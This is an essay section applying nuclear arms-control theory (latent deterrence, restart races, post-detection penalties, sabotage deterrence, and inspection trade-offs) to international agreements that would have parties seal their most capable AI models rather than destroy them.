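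In *The Abolition* (1984), the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell applied this idea to countries that already had the bomb. They would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. An aggressor would know that its victim could rearm and retaliate, and there would be no finished weapons to launch by mistake. From 1995 the political scientist Michael Mazarr developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024), Mazarr saw "enormous potential" in it but admitted in 1997 that nobody had analysed it well enough to make a final case.

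Under an agreement to limit AI capabilities, each party could seal its best model instead of destroying it. If one party cheated, the others would restart theirs. This reserve would protect honest parties if another party cheated or the agreement collapsed, and it would reduce what a cheat could hope to gain. A party that had destroyed its models would depend entirely on inspectors to find copies hidden by others. The case for keeping a reserve is therefore stronger when it is harder to verify that no copies remain.

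A reserve might also make governments more willing to sign. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can help adversaries agree to limit arms. A government with a reserve could sign at such a time without relying entirely on the next leader to keep the promise.

### A race to restart

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a world of disarmed nuclear powers might be more dangerous than one with some nuclear weapons. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) predicted that perhaps a dozen countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons. They would hold drills and choose targets among their rivals' nuclear facilities. In a crisis, each would fear that the others had already started rebuilding. The first to build a few bombs could destroy its rivals' facilities or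 demand their surrender.

Schelling also expected responsible governments to cheat. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so a careful government would have to assume that others had hidden some.

Other strategists shared his doubts. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, expected disarmed states to rush to rearm for fear that a rival might gain from a brief lead. Michael Quinlan, a former British defence official, doubted that all leaders would look far enough ahead to fear weapons that did not yet exist.

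Stored models fit Schelling's scenario uncomfortably well. He estimated that India might need a few weeks to build a bomb after disarming, whereas a finished model loads in minutes. Restarting a model also seems to take little effort and to be easy to reverse, so officials might order it as a precaution. A rival that noticed would treat this as a violation and restart its own model. According to an essay in Lawfare, participants in the AI race believe the winner could gain unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war. A government that believed this would be reluctant to wait for an inspector's report.

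The parties' reserves would also be unequal. A party whose sealed model was a year ahead of everyone else's would gain from a general restart and have less to lose if the agreement collapsed. The missile agreement that Amodei cited as a precedent had a similar gap, since it left warheads uncounted. The parties could agree to let every honest party use the best sealed model after a violation, but its owner would probably object.

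Schelling suggested that rivals could slow such a race by agreeing, in a crisis, to rearm together, up to a small deterrent force and under the inspections they had already set up for disarmament. An AI agreement could similarly specify which models the parties may restart after a violation, on how many chips and under whose supervision. Each government would then have less reason to restart its models before the others did.

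### Three ways to deter with latent capacity

Fuhrmann's book *Influence Without Arms* examines whether states have gained anything from being able to build a bomb. He distinguishes three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Nuclear version | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by proliferation | "If you do this, we will build the bomb" | "If you restart your model, we will restart ours" |
| Deterrence by delayed attack | "If you attack us, we will build a bomb and use it on you" | "If you attack us, we will restart our model and use it against you" |
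| Deterrence by doubt | A rival suspects that the state already has a bomb | A rival suspects that the state is already running a hidden model |

These methods have both succeeded and failed in the past. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would obtain nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel did. Israel built them anyway, and Egypt never obtained any. In 1991 the American general commanding the coalition against Iraq worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device, but the coalition attacked.

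Fuhrmann identifies three obstacles. Punishment comes late, so an aggressor may hope to win before then or give the threat little weight. Building a bomb is expensive and invites sanctions, so few rivals will believe a state would do it over a minor dispute. Trying to build one can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Between 1942 and 2000, governments seriously considered bombing a rival's nuclear plants in 18 cases.

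He concludes that latent deterrence has a good chance of success only when rivals know that the state can make material for a bomb, the stakes are high, and the state convinces others that it will not build one unless provoked.

Fuhrmann and his assistants identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 33 countries. In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024), he described using the data to study pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He measured whether their votes at the United Nations became more alike after one of them acquired such a plant. The rivals' positions moved 8–12% closer for at least six years if that state showed restraint, but 10–32% further apart if it was racing to build a bomb.

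In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) adds that restrained states had fewer crises and faced a lower risk that their rivals would seek nuclear weapons. Unrestrained programmes brought arms races and a risk of preventive attack.

This evidence is better than what the earlier debate had, but UN votes measure influence only indirectly. States that show restraint, such as Japan and Germany, also differ from states that race for a bomb in ways that statistical matching may not account for. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency by itself "provides few security benefits". Volpe (2023) found that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build the bomb, but many others failed.

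Iran is a discouraging recent case. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the fuel cycle. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 and again in 2026. The attacks are consistent with Fuhrmann's theory, because some officials in both countries doubted Iran's restraint, but a theory that depends on what an attacker believes is hard to disprove. Levite and Dalton expect some states to conclude from the war that only a finished weapon is enough, and others to reconsider whether being at the nuclear threshold is worth the costs and risks. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to use the strategy.

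A stored model would reduce the problem of delay, since its owner could respond within days, but it would make restraint harder to demonstrate. Volpe has argued that states very close to a bomb struggle to convince others that they won't build one, and the owner of a finished model is even closer to a usable capability than those states are.

A reserve also has to be known to deter rivals, so a secret copy gives a government some insurance but no deterrence. If the government hints that the copy exists, it is using deterrence by doubt, and its rivals will probably hide copies of their own. Deterrence by proliferation suits an agreement best, because every party can declare its reserve and promise to leave it sealed as long as the others do.

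### What a head start is worth

Suppose a party secretly runs a forbidden model and inspectors detect it after 30 days. An honest party with a sealed reserve takes seven days to restart its own model, so it is 37 days behind. One that destroyed everything has to train again, which takes 145 days in the earlier worked example, so it is 175 days behind.

How much this matters depends on what the cheat does with the time. The mildest assumption is that the model makes AI research faster by a fixed amount. If it doubles the speed, the cheat does 74 days' worth of ordinary research in 37 days. A rival that has kept working at normal speed is then 37 days' work behind, and can do that work in 18.5 days once its own model is running. Without a reserve, it would be 87.5 days behind. In both cases the cheat stays ahead, but its lead stops growing once the rival's model is running.

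The result is very different if each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Suppose that research speed doubles at regular intervals for anyone who is running the model. Once the honest party restarts, both sides double at the same rate, and the cheat remains faster by a constant factor:

**cheat's advantage in research speed = 2^(days behind ÷ doubling time in days).**

| Doubling time | With a sealed reserve (37 days behind) | After destroying everything (175 days behind) |
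|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.07 times as fast | 1.4 times |
| 90 days | 1.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 30 days | 2.4 times | 57 times |
| 10 days | 13 times | Over 100,000 times |

The last figure is unrealistic, because a research programme would run short of chips, experiments and data before it could keep doubling its speed every ten days for half a year. But the table still shows when a reserve is useful. If doubling takes a year, even the party without a reserve is only moderately slower, and the parties could reasonably destroy their models. If doubling takes one to three months, the reserve could determine whether an honest party remains competitive, but if it takes ten days, the reserve is not enough.

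Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In Gan's model of a pause, research speed doubles every year, but only because chips accumulate. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think the doubling could become much faster. A government that is unsure has some reason to want a reserve, since it would have little downside in the first row and could matter a great deal in the next two.

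Most of the 37-day lag comes from slow detection. If the honest party kept its model ready to run within a day, it would still be 31 days behind. If inspectors detected the cheating in ten days instead of 30, a party with a sealed reserve would be only 17 days behind. Sealing a model therefore delays its owner by about six days, but it gives everyone else some protection against the owner restarting the model without cause. The delay is worth accepting, provided that the seal is a real barrier, such as a key split among several governments.

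The case for a reserve also weakens as training takes less computation. If new methods cut the computation to a tenth, the party that destroyed everything could retrain in 14.5 days and would be 44.5 days behind, barely a week more than a party with a reserve. If the model took ten times as much computation, retraining would take years, and the reserve would be almost irreplaceable.

Chips could matter as much as weights. A cheat that has to hide might use 1,000 chips, while an honest party could restart openly on 100,000. On Gan's assumption, 100 times as many chips make research ten times as fast. With a doubling time of 30 days, the honest party would then be about four times as fast as the cheat after the 37-day delay, but after a 175-day delay the cheat would be almost six times as fast as the honest party. This calculation favors the cheat by assuming that 1,000 chips are enough to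 keep up the same doubling time.

A reserve would not undo the damage if the cheat used the model to make a pathogen in the first 30 days.

### After detection

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms controllers worried too much about detecting violations and too little about what came next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless the state expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He repeated the point in the article "After Detection—What?" (1961).

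Iklé divided military responses to a violation into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected restorative measures alone to be a poor deterrent. In what Iklé called "heads you lose, tails we're even", the violator gains if it goes undetected and loses nothing if caught.

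A sealed reserve is a restorative measure, and an incomplete one, since the cheat keeps some of its lead. Suppose a cheat gains G if it escapes detection and loses L if others catch and punish it, and that the chance of detection is p. Cheating does not pay if

**L > G × (1 − p) ÷ p.**

If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching the cheat, a penalty of about a twentieth of the gain is enough to deter cheating. If they have only a 20% chance, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. Small hidden sites may well be that hard to detect, so an agreement that relied on reserves alone would leave a considerable temptation to cheat.

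The parties could add penalties. A violator might lose access to its own sealed model, or the others might cut off its supply of chips and raise their own limits. Iklé warned that those imposing such measures must accept a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and a greater risk of an arms race. Wagman argues that because perfect verification of an AI agreement between the United States and China is impossible, the realistic aim is to make cheating detectable and the penalties severe enough that complying is the rational choice.

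Governments often fail to punish violations. Iklé expected economic sanctions to fade as injured countries put other interests first, and he thought people would forget a violation too quickly for world opinion to punish anyone for long. Roberts adds that a violation of a multilateral treaty may threaten only a few of its parties. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's. Allies may also doubt the evidence, as many did in the 1980s when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

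The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, says Washington typically hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Roberts is less pessimistic. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of which had their own bodies for handling disputes.

In the worked example, if governments argued for 60 days before unsealing their models, the honest party would be 97 days behind instead of 37. With a doubling time of 30 days, the cheat would be more than nine times as fast.

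An agreement could avoid this by letting each party open its own reserve a fixed number of days after inspectors report a violation, unless a large majority objects. But an automatic rule would turn a false alarm into a general restart, the kind of race Schelling feared. The parties could reduce that risk by opening their reserves in steps, running the stored models first on a few monitored chips and only later at full scale.

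### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no reserve. They argued that no state would make a bid for dominance through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommended that states build large data centres away from cities, consider inspections and make clear how they would escalate.

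The threat is most plausible against a long training run at a large, visible site, because attackers would have months to act. The proposal also doesn't depend on international institutions, which Ford considers less reliable than deterrence among rivals.

Stored models make it harder to rely on sabotage. Once training is finished, the owner can copy the weights to several places, so destroying the data centre removes only one way of running them. Similarly, Iran's uranium probably survived the bombing of its enrichment plants. An attacker could still limit large-scale use by destroying chips, but it would have little time. States that relied on sabotage would therefore have to strike before training ended, when the evidence of a rival's intentions might be weakest.

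The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to hide spare copies and could endanger the reserves that honest parties were relying on. Schelling noticed a similar weakness in proposals to store warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together. For a sealed model, the targets would be the encrypted files, the pieces of the key and the chips. Backup files and spare key pieces could replace those that were destroyed, but the chips would be harder to protect because a restart at full scale needs a large and visible site.

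### Inspection and secrecy

An inspection that shows a state is complying can also show a rival where to strike. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. Inspections must reveal enough for others to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

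"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds this trade-off between transparency and security in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use them to overthrow it. Other countries took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits then were on large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

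Coe and Vaynman also calculate when an agreement without inspections can last. Leaving out the cost of arming, the condition is

**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.**

Here λ is the chance that a cheat acquires the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that intelligence agencies catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save from the agreement, and G is what the cheat gains by being armed instead of caught and punished.

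For a training run of about five months, λ might be 0.2 a month. If τ is 0.5, the agreement can last as long as S is at least a third of G. For a stored model, λ is close to 1, because the owner can start it in a day. The terms with τ then disappear, so S must be at least as large as G however good the intelligence is. Coe and Vaynman designed their formal model for weapons that take many periods to build, so applying it to stored AI models stretches it. They also assume that everyone learns at once when a state has armed, whereas a hidden AI model could go undetected. Even so, the calculation shows why better detection does much less to restrain a party that can already run a forbidden model than one that still has to train it.

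The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies on two features. The first is how easily others can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

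| | Specialised | In use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". AI appears to belong there, since companies, hospitals and armies all use the same chips. Those chips can also switch models within a day, and the speed of conversion affects how easily others can tell the uses apart. The inspectors that AI Frontiers wants to place in laboratories would also see research methods of great value to a rival. To avoid this trade-off, some proposals would use trusted computers that report only whether a developer has complied. Vaynman and Volpe's record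 mostly covers older inspection methods, so it does not rule out that such computers could work.

Sealed reserves would be much easier to inspect than working data centres, because a vault of encrypted disks holds no other activity for inspectors to discover. If an agreement required parties to seal their models, inspectors could therefore verify the declared reserves fairly easily. Verifying that parties had destroyed every copy would depend much more on searches of company networks and military sites, which few governments would accept.
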